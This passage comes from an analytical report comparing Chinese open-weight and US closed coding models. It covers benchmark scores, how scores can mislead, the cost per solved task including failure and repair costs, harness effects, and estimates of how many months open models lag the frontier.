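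Outsiders can't inspect PortBench, which covers only one kind of programming. In May CAISI promised a detailed description, but its July assessment still described the benchmark in only two sentences. However, the test is useful because its tasks are private, and evidence from other kinds of programming also puts the US closed models ahead. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 284 public tasks written by software engineers, which involved answering questions about a codebase, writing tests, and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). In the same minimal harness, Opus 4.7 passed 38.9% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 38.0%, while the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5, passed 24.0%.

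The way CAISI accessed the models could also have favoured the closed ones. It ran V4 Pro on its own servers but used the US models through cloud services, so US companies may have had a chance to see PortBench tasks. *How far behind are open models?* (Ihle et al., 2026) raises this concern about the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI. The effect on PortBench is probably small, since a leak could only help models trained after an earlier PortBench run.

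CAISI says its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompt, harness and token limits. A reader of Ihle and colleagues' post noted a similar gap on ARC-AGI-2, where CAISI's scores of 63% for Opus 4.6 and 79% for GPT-5.5 were about six points below the official ones. A co-author of the post replied that mixing CAISI's results with other people's is not ideal. CAISI's scores are therefore best compared only with each other, though the gap doesn't look like bias against DeepSeek, since the US models also scored lower.

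### GLM-5.2 against two US models

When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, it placed the model's coding ability between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The evidence depends heavily on the benchmark:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 62.1% | 69.2% | 58.6% |
| FrontierSWE | 74.4% | 75.1% | 72.6% |
| DeepSWE | 46.2% | not listed | 70.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified, run by CAISI | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
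| PortBench, run by CAISI | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |

The SWE-bench Pro scores come from a leaderboard that Peng and colleagues used to choose models for their study. The FrontierSWE and DeepSWE scores come from a comparison by CodingFleet, which sells access to both GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5. That comparison relied largely on Z.ai's own table. CAISI ran the last two tests itself.

GLM-5.2 beat GPT-5.5 by 3.5 points on SWE-bench Pro but lost to it by 24 on DeepSWE and 36 on PortBench. All three benchmarks involve realistic software work, so a report could accurately cite either a small lead or a large deficit for GLM-5.2. The ranking of US models also depends on the benchmark. Opus 4.8 was 11 points ahead of GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Pro and 17 behind on PortBench. Some of the apparent gap between Chinese and US models therefore reflects differences in what individual models are good at.

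CodingFleet attributes GLM-5.2's poor DeepSWE result to OpenAI's harness but gives no measurements to support this. Kimi K3's results don't suggest that the harness matters much on this benchmark. Moonshot reports that K3 scored 67.5% in Moonshot's own harness and 67.3% in a minimal one. These scores put K3 within three points of GPT-5.5, which GLM-5.2 had trailed by 24 points a month earlier.

In CAISI's tests, the gap between Chinese open-weight and US closed-weight models on SWE-bench Verified has not narrowed steadily. In late 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 56.2% and Opus 4, by then an older model, scored 66.7%. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points in April 2026, and GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 12 points in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), also from July, covers hacking skills rather than general software engineering.

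### Results for the autumn 2026 models

Surge AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, has scored Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 on a coding benchmark called sudo L7. The name refers to the grades that technology companies give engineers, where L3 is junior and L7 very senior. Across 60 tasks, agents have to work in unfamiliar systems, choose between designs, spot hidden risks and recognise when technically correct code is still the wrong thing to ship. This is a stricter standard than functional accuracy alone. The ranking in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, which dates from late October at the earliest, includes these scores:

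| Model | Weights | sudo L7 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | closed, US | 50.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed, US | 45.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | closed, US | 33.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | closed, US | 32.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | closed, US | 31.1% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | open, Chinese | 16.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | closed, US | 16.1% |
| Muse Wonder | closed, US | 16.1% |
| Inkling 2 Small | open, US | 14.1% |
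| Kimi K3 | open, Chinese | 12.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | open, Chinese | 9.4% |

K3.1 Pro succeeded just over a third as often as Opus 5.5. With only 60 tasks, a score near 17% has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, so the ranking in the lower half of the table is uncertain. The gap to Opus 5.5, however, is far too large to be due to chance. The top five models all come from Anthropic and OpenAI. Google's and Meta's closed models did no better than K3.1 Pro.

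Surge AI's ranking leaves out Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra succeed models near the top of the table, so including them would probably not shrink the closed models' lead. In Surge AI's test of finance work, V4.1 Flash scored 12.5%, compared with 17.0% for K3.1 Pro, 11.0% for GLM-5.3 and 42.5% for Opus 5.5. Finance scores are only a rough guide to coding ability, but these give no reason to expect V4.1 Flash to beat the larger K3.1 Pro at coding.

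The results on Terminal-Bench 4.0 are very different. K3.1 Pro scored 67% when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran it at launch, the highest score the firm had recorded for any model at the time, according to 字母榜's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026). In Moonshot's own run, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, Opus 5.5 66.4% and GPT-6 Astra 58.2%. Terminal-Bench is one of ten tests in Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, on which K3.1 Pro scored 55 in October, behind Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 53, as Willison reported. Most of the other tests in the index have little to do with code.

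As of late 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model matches the leading US models on terminal tasks that a program can check, but is well behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on tasks that require an engineer's judgement. Amazon's comparison fits this pattern, with K3.1 Pro ahead on a public coding benchmark and behind on Amazon's held-out tasks.

### How scores mislead

Training can raise a benchmark score by more than it improves the model's general ability. K3.1 Pro is K3 with more training, which raised its Terminal-Bench 4.0 score from 13% to about 66% but its sudo L7 score by only 4.5 points. Moonshot AI attributes the improvement to much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards successful attempts (*Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). GLM-5.3 made a similar jump without a new base model, scoring 28.3% on Terminal-Bench 3.0 against GLM-5.2's 4.6%,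 according to baeke.info (2026).

Developers can tune a model to a benchmark without training on the actual test questions. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that developers can build practice tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on the average of the benchmarks they selected, but they still preferred Fable for daily work, partly because of the products Anthropic has built around it. Alternatively, K3.1 Pro may really have become much better at work with checkable answers, while sudo L7 measures something else. We can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

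A gap that is consistently wider on private tests than on public ones is better evidence of training towards the test. Ihle and colleagues compared 9 public and 8 private benchmarks and found that open models trailed closed models by almost twice as much on the private benchmarks. They suspect that developers fail to filter out all benchmark data, tune their models to the tests, or both. Raghavendra and colleagues looked for memorised answers directly by comparing the agents' code with the reference solutions, and found no clear sign of them.

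A test is too strict if it rejects a correct solution, for example because it expects an error message with exact wording that the issue never mentions. Raghavendra and colleagues guarded against this by requiring a correct reference solution to pass every check and having three experts audit each task. Tests can also be too loose and accept bad work. Every model would have passed 60 to 80% of their refactoring tasks on automatic tests alone. Scores fell sharply once a second model also graded whether the code was easy to maintain and whether the agent had removed the old version. Open-weight models lost the most ground on these two criteria, so a benchmark that relies only on tests can make them look closer to the frontier than they are.

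Bad hosting, by contrast, makes open-weight models look worse than they are. Testers with private tasks often use outside hosts rather than the Chinese developers' own services, to keep the tasks secret. Ihle and colleagues warn that such hosts sometimes run a model with subtle faults, which would widen the gap on private benchmarks in particular. These faults show up when the same model scores differently on different hosts, or scores below the developer's published result. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's scores on two benchmarks before it tested GLM-5.2. It used a compressed version of the model because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its own customers. Both benchmarks consist of questions with short answers, though, so the check could miss a fault in how the model calls tools.

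Compression may matter more in daily work than on benchmarks. Peng and colleagues studied a Pegatron developer who switched from Opus to GLM models compressed to four bits per weight. The share of code changes that repaired earlier mistakes rose from 45.9% to 74.9%, a much bigger difference than the 7-point gap between Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 on SWE-bench Pro would suggest. The developer changed the model, harness and compression at the same time, so the study can't separate their effects.

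Sellers' own benchmark scores can be accurate. Artificial Analysis got a slightly higher Terminal-Bench score for K3.1 Pro than Moonshot had claimed. Testers need only paid access to a model to run a benchmark on it, contrary to Maier's (2026) claim at launch, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, that nobody outside Moonshot could check its numbers until the weights came out. Sellers can mislead more easily through their choice of benchmarks, harness and rival models.

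Even a public leaderboard may consist of results reported by the companies selling the models. In an audit that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote for Ihle and colleagues, only 6 of the 17 benchmarks had a single independent tester running every model in a comparable way. Terminal-Bench was not one of the 6, because its leaderboard accepts outside submissions, whose harnesses vary.

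## Computing the cost of a solved task

A buyer who wants working code needs to know the price of a finished task, which depends on the cost of an attempt and on how often attempts succeed. If an attempt costs c on average and succeeds with probability p, then 100 attempts cost 100c and solve 100p tasks. This gives:

cost per solved task = c / p

At $0.50 an attempt and a 62% success rate, a solved task costs $0.81. The cost per attempt, c, includes failed attempts, because sellers bill for them too, and anything else that an attempt uses up. For example, in *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write and improve control programs for simulated robots. They spent about $36,500 on the language models and an estimated $70,000 on the computers that ran the simulations.

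### Adding the cost of a failure

Dividing c by p leaves out the people involved. Somebody has to notice that the agent failed, and then undo or repair the damage before the agent tries again. If this costs F each time, the formula becomes:

cost per solved task = (c + F(1 − p)) / p

In a hypothetical example, model A solves 62% of tasks at $0.50 an attempt, and model B solves 69% at $2.50. The success rates are close to those of GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, but the costs are invented.

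| Cost of a failure (F) | Model A, per solved task | Model B, per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0.81 | $3.62 |
| $10 | $6.94 | $8.12 |
| $17 | $11.23 | $11.26 |
| $40 | $25.32 | $21.59 |

Model A costs less per solved task until a failure costs about $17. In general, the break-even cost of a failure is (c₂p₁ − c₁p₂) / (p₂ − p₁), where c is the cost per attempt, p is the success rate, and models 1 and 2 are the cheaper and the more accurate one. Here it is $1.205 / 0.07, or $17.21, which pays for about ten minutes of a developer's time at $100 an hour.

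The break-even point is sensitive to the gap in success rates because the gap is in the denominator of the calculation. If the success rates were 44% and 78%, a gap as wide as the one CAISI found between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 on PortBench, model A would lose its advantage once a failure cost more than about $2. A buyer who relies on a benchmark with a small gap could therefore choose the wrong model for work where the gap is large.

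The formula assumes that the agent retries after each failure with the same chance of success. Agents often fail repeatedly at the same task, so retries help less than the formula implies. If a developer finishes the failed tasks by hand instead, every task gets done, so the cost per task is c + F(1 − p), with no division by p. The break-even point in the example then rises to about $29.

### Opus in the cloud against GLM on a firm's own machines

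Peng and colleagues counted repairs in the daily work of one developer, the lead author, over two consecutive 28-day periods, the second ending on 5 July 2026. In the first period, the developer used Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. In the second, the developer used compressed versions of GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 in OpenCode, an open-source harness, on Pegatron's own Nvidia machines. The developer worked on the same production software throughout, with the same automatic checks and human reviews, and produced about 76,000 lines of new code with Opus and about 80,000 with GLM.

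The researchers counted a commit (a saved change to the code) as a repair if its message contained a word such as "fix" or "bug". They found 113 repairs in the Opus period and 275 in the GLM period.

| Cost over 28 days | Opus, cloud | GLM, shared machine | GLM, reserved machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens or machine time | $8,785 | $2,560 | $10,752 |
| Electricity, staff, space | none | $893 | $893 |
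| Repairs, 15 minutes each | $989 | $2,406 | $2,406 |
| **Total** | **$9,774** | **$5,859** | **$14,051** |

The machine has four Nvidia B200 chips, the smallest set that can hold the compressed GLM-5.2, and rents for $16 an hour. Self-hosting cost 40% less than Opus when the developer paid for 160 of the period's 672 hours and colleagues paid for the rest. It cost 44% more than Opus when one developer paid for every hour. The two options cost the same when the developer paid for about 405 hours.

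In the totals, each repair costs $8.75, which is 15 minutes of a Taiwanese developer's time at $35 an hour. The shared machine saved $5,332 on computing but came with 162 more repairs, so it stays cheaper until a repair costs about $33, or 15 minutes at $132 an hour. Some employers in richer countries pay that much and would save little or nothing.

The result also depends on what Anthropic charged that summer. Rereading cached input accounted for $7,601 of the $8,785 Opus bill, and Anthropic has since cut that rate. At the September prices of Opus 5.5, the same tokens would cost about $3,990. With repairs, the total would be about $4,980, which is less than the cost of the shared machine. This assumes that a newer model would use as many tokens and that chip rent has not changed.

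Running GLM privately also cost much more than buying it from Z.ai. At Z.ai's list prices, the 906 million tokens the developer used in the GLM period would have cost about $400, compared with $3,453 for the shared machine and its upkeep. In return for the extra money, Pegatron kept its code on its own network.

### Why a small benchmark gap became a large repair gap

Opus 4.8 leads GLM-5.2 by 7 points on SWE-bench Pro, but the GLM period needed 2.4 times as many repairs. Comparing failure rates explains part of the difference. Opus fails 30.8% of the tasks and GLM 37.9%, so GLM fails 23% more often. To reach 2.4 times as many repairs, each GLM failure would still have to need about twice as much repair as an Opus failure.

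That is plausible, because a benchmark counts a failed task once, while a bad change in working software can lead to a series of fixes. The longest unbroken run of repair commits was 18 with Opus and 58 with GLM. Small errors also add up over an agent's steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 50 steps without a mistake 61% of the time, compared with 36% for a model that gets each step right 98% of the time.

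The kinds of mistakes differed too. GLM needed 29 repairs for misuse of the project's own functions or outside libraries, compared with 3 for Opus, and 20 for syntax or data type errors, compared with 2 for Opus. GLM-5.2's context window is as large as Opus's, so a shortage of context does not explain these mistakes. Most of GLM's repairs were for logic mistakes, 196 compared with 61 for Opus. Opus needed more repairs only for test maintenance, 47 compared with 30 for GLM, and Peng and colleagues found that much of this had nothing to do with the model. Without that category, GLM needed 3.7 times as many repairs as Opus.

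The set-up probably also contributed. Anthropic develops Claude Code and Opus together, while OpenCode has to work with models from many companies, and compression may have made GLM less accurate. The developer knew what the study was testing and had some control over the commit messages that the count depends on. The study is good evidence that a benchmark gap can understate the cost of switching, but one developer's experience isn't enough to estimate by how much.

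### Counting only the tasks that both models solve

CAISI left failed tasks out of its cost comparison. It compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on seven benchmarks, averaging the spending on the tasks in each benchmark that both models had solved. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

Restricting the comparison to tasks both models solved prevents a model from looking cheap because it solved only the easy ones, but it leaves out the cost of failures. Suppose that, for two models, a successful attempt costs $1 and a failed one $3, and that one model solves 90% of tasks and the other 50%. CAISI's measure would rate them equal at $1, although with failures included the first costs $1.33 per solved task and the second $4. The distortion is probably small for V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini on SWE-bench Verified, where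 they solved 74% and 73% of the tasks.

CAISI left two of its nine benchmarks out of the cost comparison. It excluded PortBench because its method could not handle partial scores, and the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 because a technical fault had spoiled GPT-5.4 mini's run. These were the only two held-out benchmarks, so every cost figure comes from a public test. Of the seven remaining benchmarks, only SWE-bench Verified is about general software engineering.

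CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini as the reference model by removing every US model that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. Only GPT-5.4 mini was left. This gives a like-for-like comparison, but it can exclude models that cost less per solved task, because a model with expensive tokens may use fewer of them or fail less often. GPT-5.5, for example, was excluded. It cost about three times as much as V4 Pro for input tokens and nearly nine times as much for output tokens, so it would have needed far fewer tokens to be cheaper per solved task, and CAISI's figures don't show whether it was. The selection also relies on public benchmarks, on which the gap between Chinese and US models tends to be smallest.

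CAISI used V4 Pro's standard rates rather than DeepSeek's launch discount, which took 75% off them. At the discounted rates, V4 Pro would have been cheaper on all seven benchmarks, by at least 65%.

### What the harness does to the bill

The harness can change the cost of a solved task more than the model does, although the most striking figure for this is doubtful. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two Chinese models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. They divided all the tokens used, including those of failed runs, by the number of tasks solved:

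| Harness | Qwen: solved | Qwen: tokens per solved task | MiniMax: solved | MiniMax: tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,142 | 38% | 36,950 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 841,201 | 46% | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,147,740 | 46% | 1,546,977 |

OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, while switching models within a harness changed the count by about a third at most. But Goose probably reports only part of what it sends. Its figures come to about 13,500 tokens for an average Qwen run of 18 turns, or 750 a turn, far fewer than an agent's record of its work normally takes. Vats and Golev also mention differences in token accounting as a likely cause of the gap. OpenCode and OpenHands reported their tokens in the same way, and OpenCode used 1.4 times as many as OpenHands with Qwen and 1.8 times as many with MiniMax. The difference in dollars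 would be smaller still if most of the extra tokens were cached input.

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Mobile*, measured dollars directly. They gave agents 50 feature requests from the iPhone app of the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu and tested 22 combinations of harness and model. Cursor and OpenAI's Codex are commercial harnesses like Claude Code. Dividing the cost per task by the success rate gives the last column:

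| Model | Harness | Solved | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Cursor | 12% | $3.50 | $29 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | 8% | $4.00 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Codex | 4% | $3.50 | $88 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | OpenCode | 2% | $9.33 | $467 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Cursor | 12% | $2.00 | $17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OpenCode | 4% | $3.50 | $88 |
| GLM-4.6 | Codex | 12% | $1.30 | $11 |
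| GLM-4.6 | OpenCode | 8% | $0.13 | $1.63 |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenCode | 6% | $0.02 | $0.33 |

Sonnet solved three times as many tasks in Cursor as in OpenCode, and Opus solved six times as many. Moving Opus from OpenCode to Cursor cut the cost of a solved task by a factor of 16, while switching from Opus to the best-value model within Cursor cut it by less than half. These ratios are rough because there were only 50 tasks, so a 12% success rate means six solved tasks and a 2% rate means one. The tests checked only the text of the code changes, without running the app.

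The table also shows why F matters most when success is rare. GPT-5.1 in OpenCode appears to cost only $0.33 per solved task, but it fails about 16 times for every success, compared with about seven times for GLM-4.6 in Codex. If spotting and discarding a failed attempt costs more than $1.26, GLM-4.6 in Codex is cheaper.

Harnesses can also affect F, because some failures are easier to notice than others. Vats and Golev sorted the failed runs by type. In 14 of its 100 runs, OpenHands accepted a plausible but wrong solution, which a developer would have to find by checking the work. Goose and OpenCode had no such failures. Goose tended to stop when it was stuck, and OpenCode more often ran out of time, both of which a developer notices immediately.

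The model mattered more than the harness in a third study. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization*, tested GLM-5.2, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenCode, OpenHands and Claude Code. The agents had to find and fix what had slowed down an application made of many small cooperating programs. Averaged over the harnesses, GLM recovered 12.7 points more of the lost speed than DeepSeek. The harnesses differed by about 3 points, which could be chance. Vats and Golev also found that harnesses hardly changed success rates, so a harness may usually affect the cost of an attempt more than its chance of success. Zhang, Guan and colleagues did not compare costs, but their results bear on the cost of finding failures. In almost half of the runs that scored zero, the agent's code worked correctly but wasn't faster, a failure that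 can only be found by measuring speed.

### When a dearer model is better value

Sehgal, Hou and colleagues (2026) concluded in *FormulaCode* that the more expensive models they tested gave better value, partly because weaker ones used more tokens. They asked agents to speed up scientific software and compared the results with improvements written by experts. The models date from 2025, and the only open-weight one was Alibaba's Qwen 3 Coder.

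The paper's main measure of value is flawed. It divides an agent's advantage over the experts by the cost of running the agent. Every agent did worse than the experts overall, so the advantages were negative, and dividing a negative number by a larger cost brings it closer to zero. An agent that trails the experts can thus improve its score by spending more. The finding about token use does not depend on this measure, so it is the better reason to doubt that low token prices mean cheap results.

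Chen and colleagues tested newer models in their robotics study. Each agent wrote a control program and then had two rounds of feedback in which to improve it. These are the shares of held-out test cases that the final programs handled:

| Model | Final success |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5, lowest effort | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5, highest effort | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 64% |
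| GPT-6 Astra | 48% |
| Kimi K3 | 46% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 44% |

Price and success were only weakly related here. GPT-6 Astra's list prices are two and a half times those of Opus 5.5, but it did far worse than Opus 5.5 and only slightly better than DeepSeek V4. Opus 5 did no better at its highest reasoning setting, which normally uses more tokens, than at its lowest, although a setting in between reached 81%. On the mix of tokens that agents use, Kimi K3 costs nearly as much per token as Opus 5.5, so it would have had to use far fewer tokens to be as good value. DeepSeek V4 is so much cheaper per token that it could still have the lowest c / p, provided that failures cost little. Chen and colleagues compared the models on only five tasks, and writing control programs for robots is a specialised kind of coding.

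### Totals for whole benchmarks and workloads

Several widely quoted cost figures are totals or averages for a whole set of tasks, whether or not the model solved them. Artificial Analysis publishes the average cost of a task in its Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GLM-5.2* states that the calculation covers input, cached input, cache writes and reasoning tokens. The average is therefore a better guide to spending than list prices, but it is still the cost of attempting a task, not of solving one. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 vs Claude Sonnet 4.6* puts it at $0.44 for GLM-5.2, about a third of the $1.22 for Sonnet 4.6. For a later version of the index, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort) vs. GLM-5.2 (max)* lists $1.79 per task for Sonnet 5 and $2,086 for running the whole index once. The tasks changed between versions, so the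 rise from $1.22 to $1.79 does not show that Sonnet became more expensive to use.

Reports by companies that have switched models usually leave out the success rate as well. *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI，OpenRouter平台占比一度达到46%* (许, 2026) summarises, for a Chinese financial news site, a July 2026 CNBC report on US companies moving to Chinese models. The start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek in June, and its chief executive, Flo Crivello, expected to save millions of dollars within months. Nothing in the account shows whether Lindy's agents completed as much work as before.

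The same report put GLM-5.2 within a point of Opus 4.8 on an agent benchmark at about a fifth of the cost. That ratio matches their list prices for the chatbot mix of three input tokens to one output token. On the mix that agents use, GLM-5.2 costs about 35% as much per token as Opus 4.8, not counting any difference in how many tokens the two models use.

People also cite CNBC's July coverage for totals of $4,811, $3,357 and $544 for similar work. These totals do not appear in 许's summary, and it is unclear what the work was. They are of the same order as the $2,086 that Artificial Analysis lists for a full run of its index, so they may be the costs of running a benchmark suite, but this is a guess. The ninefold difference between the highest and lowest totals cannot be converted into a cost per solved task without the number of tasks and the share each model solved.

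## Dating the performance gap

The performance gap can also be measured as a lag, the time between a closed-weight model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. Estimates for 2026 range from about six weeks to ten months. They are based on different tests and different methods of converting scores into months.

### From scores to months

The simplest method is to find the first closed-weight model that scored at least as high as the open-weight one and count the days between the two. Raschka does this with Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which puts old and new models on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 reached on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so the lag was 64 days, or 52 days counting from the launch on 23 October. The lag grows by a day every day until a higher-scoring open-weight model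 comes out, and by 3 December it was 93 days. Raschka's other figures (71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3) are also measured on the day the weights came out, when the lag is shortest, so they are lower than an average over all days.

Because two models rarely have exactly the same score, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), compares K3 with the US models just below and just above it. On an index from the research group Epoch AI, those were GPT-5.3 Codex, released 5.3 months before K3, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released 4.4 months before it. The other method is to fit one trend line to the best US scores over time and another to the best Chinese scores, then measure the horizontal distance between them, which was 6.1 months. Trend lines depend less on a single release, but they smooth over sudden changes.

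Ihle and colleagues' *How far behind are open models?* sets score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measures how long after a closed model an open model reached each one. Suppose closed models reach 40% in January, 50% in April and 60% in July, and an open model jumps from 35% to 60% in October. Matching the top score gives a lag of three months, but thresholds at those three scores give lags of nine, six and three months, or six on average. The method includes the time each gap lasted before a new model closed it, so it gives longer lags when open models improve in large steps.

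These methods all measure past gaps, so a buyer who wants to know when an open-weight model will match today's best closed model needs a forecast. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic released it to selected organisations on 7 April. A projection of Moonshot's own trend gave late December. K3.1 Pro may have matched Mythos Preview sooner. scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview is about as strong as Claude Fable 5, which K3.1 Pro had passed on Raschka's chart by 4 November. However, the forecast used Epoch's index, on which Chinese models tend to do worse.

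### Points on a composite index

News reports often give the gap in points on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which averages tests of mostly practical work. The gap has moved a great deal in a few months:

| Date | Best open-weight model | Best closed-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, 57 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | 3 |
| October 2026, before K3.1 Pro | about 46 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 12 |
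| October 2026, with K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 55 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 3 |

The July scores come from *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* and the October scores from Willison. Artificial Analysis said in October that K3.1 Pro would cut the gap from 12 points to 3 once its weights were released, which implies a score of about 46 for the previous best open model. K3 had not become worse since July. Artificial Analysis changes the tests in the index between versions, so scores from different versions shouldn't be plotted on the same chart. Raschka used the Progress Index for this reason.

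EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put K3.1 Pro at only 46 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis index in December, 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models. Artificial Analysis may have revised the index again, or EconoTimes may have reported an older model's score, since the October figures imply a score of 46 for the best open model before K3.1 Pro.

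### CAISI's ability model

An average of test scores treats an easy test and a hard one alike. CAISI uses a method from educational testing, item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each task along with the ability of each model. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the probability that the model solves the task is a logistic function of the difference:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

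A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), are e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When two models attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds therefore depends only on the difference in their abilities. CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It reports ability on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of success.

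GPT-5.5 has 1260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800. The difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by 3^(460/200), or about 12.5. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 80% of the time, its odds are 4 to 1. V4 Pro's odds are 4 / 12.5 = 0.32, which is a success rate of 0.32 / 1.32, or 24%. The same gap in ability matters less on easy tasks:

| GPT-5.5 solves the task | DeepSeek V4 Pro solves it |
|---|---|
| 99% of the time | 89% |
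| 95% | 60% |
| 80% | 24% |
| 50% | 7% |

UK AISI and CAISI later described the scale as a tenfold change in odds for every 400 points. This is slightly steeper and changes the 24% to 22%.

The table applies to single tasks, not to whole benchmarks. A benchmark mixes tasks that both systems nearly always solve with tasks that neither can, which is one reason V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by only 7 points on SWE-bench Verified. The statistical model also gives each AI system a single ability score for all tasks, so it can't show that a system is good at mathematics but bad at hacking.

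V4 Pro scores about the same as GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months earlier. The US frontier therefore gained some 460 points in that time, or about 54 a month. At this rate, the 28-point margin of error on V4 Pro's score equals only about two weeks of progress.

The estimated gap depends far more on the choice of tests than on the margin of error. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. CAISI weights its five subject areas equally but ran V4 Pro on only one test each in cybersecurity and abstract reasoning, so those two tests count as much as all five in mathematics and natural science. V4 Pro scored 32% in cybersecurity against GPT-5.5's 71%, and 46% in abstract reasoning against 79%. It was within three points of GPT-5.5 on the three mathematics tests, which together make up one fifth of the weight.

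### The estimates compared

Epoch AI's index also uses item response theory, but Epoch combines results from many sources and does not require a score for every model on every test. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent frontier model that was not significantly better. It recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted the open model as caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the resamples. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model is required to have the higher score.

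The 5% rule favors open models, and favors them more when the scores are uncertain. Epoch also found an average gap of 8 points and compared it with the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released eight and a half months apart. Depending on the interpretation, the same data support a lag of anywhere from four months to more than eight.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures only how well models can attack computer systems. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* reported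 that K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new, better-protected networks. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

| Estimate | Models or period | Tests | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch's index | average over the period | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Epoch's index | daily average, 5% rule | 4 months |
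| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 16 benchmarks, public and held-out | ability scores, trend lines | 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | spring 2026 | 9 public benchmarks | thresholds | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | spring 2026 | 8 private benchmarks | thresholds | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, July 2026 | hacking tasks and networks | most similar closed model | 4 to 7 months |
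| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Intelligence Index | neighbouring models / trend lines | 1.5 / 2.9 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Epoch's index | neighbouring models / trend lines | 5.3 / 6.1 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | Progress Index | earliest match | 2 months |
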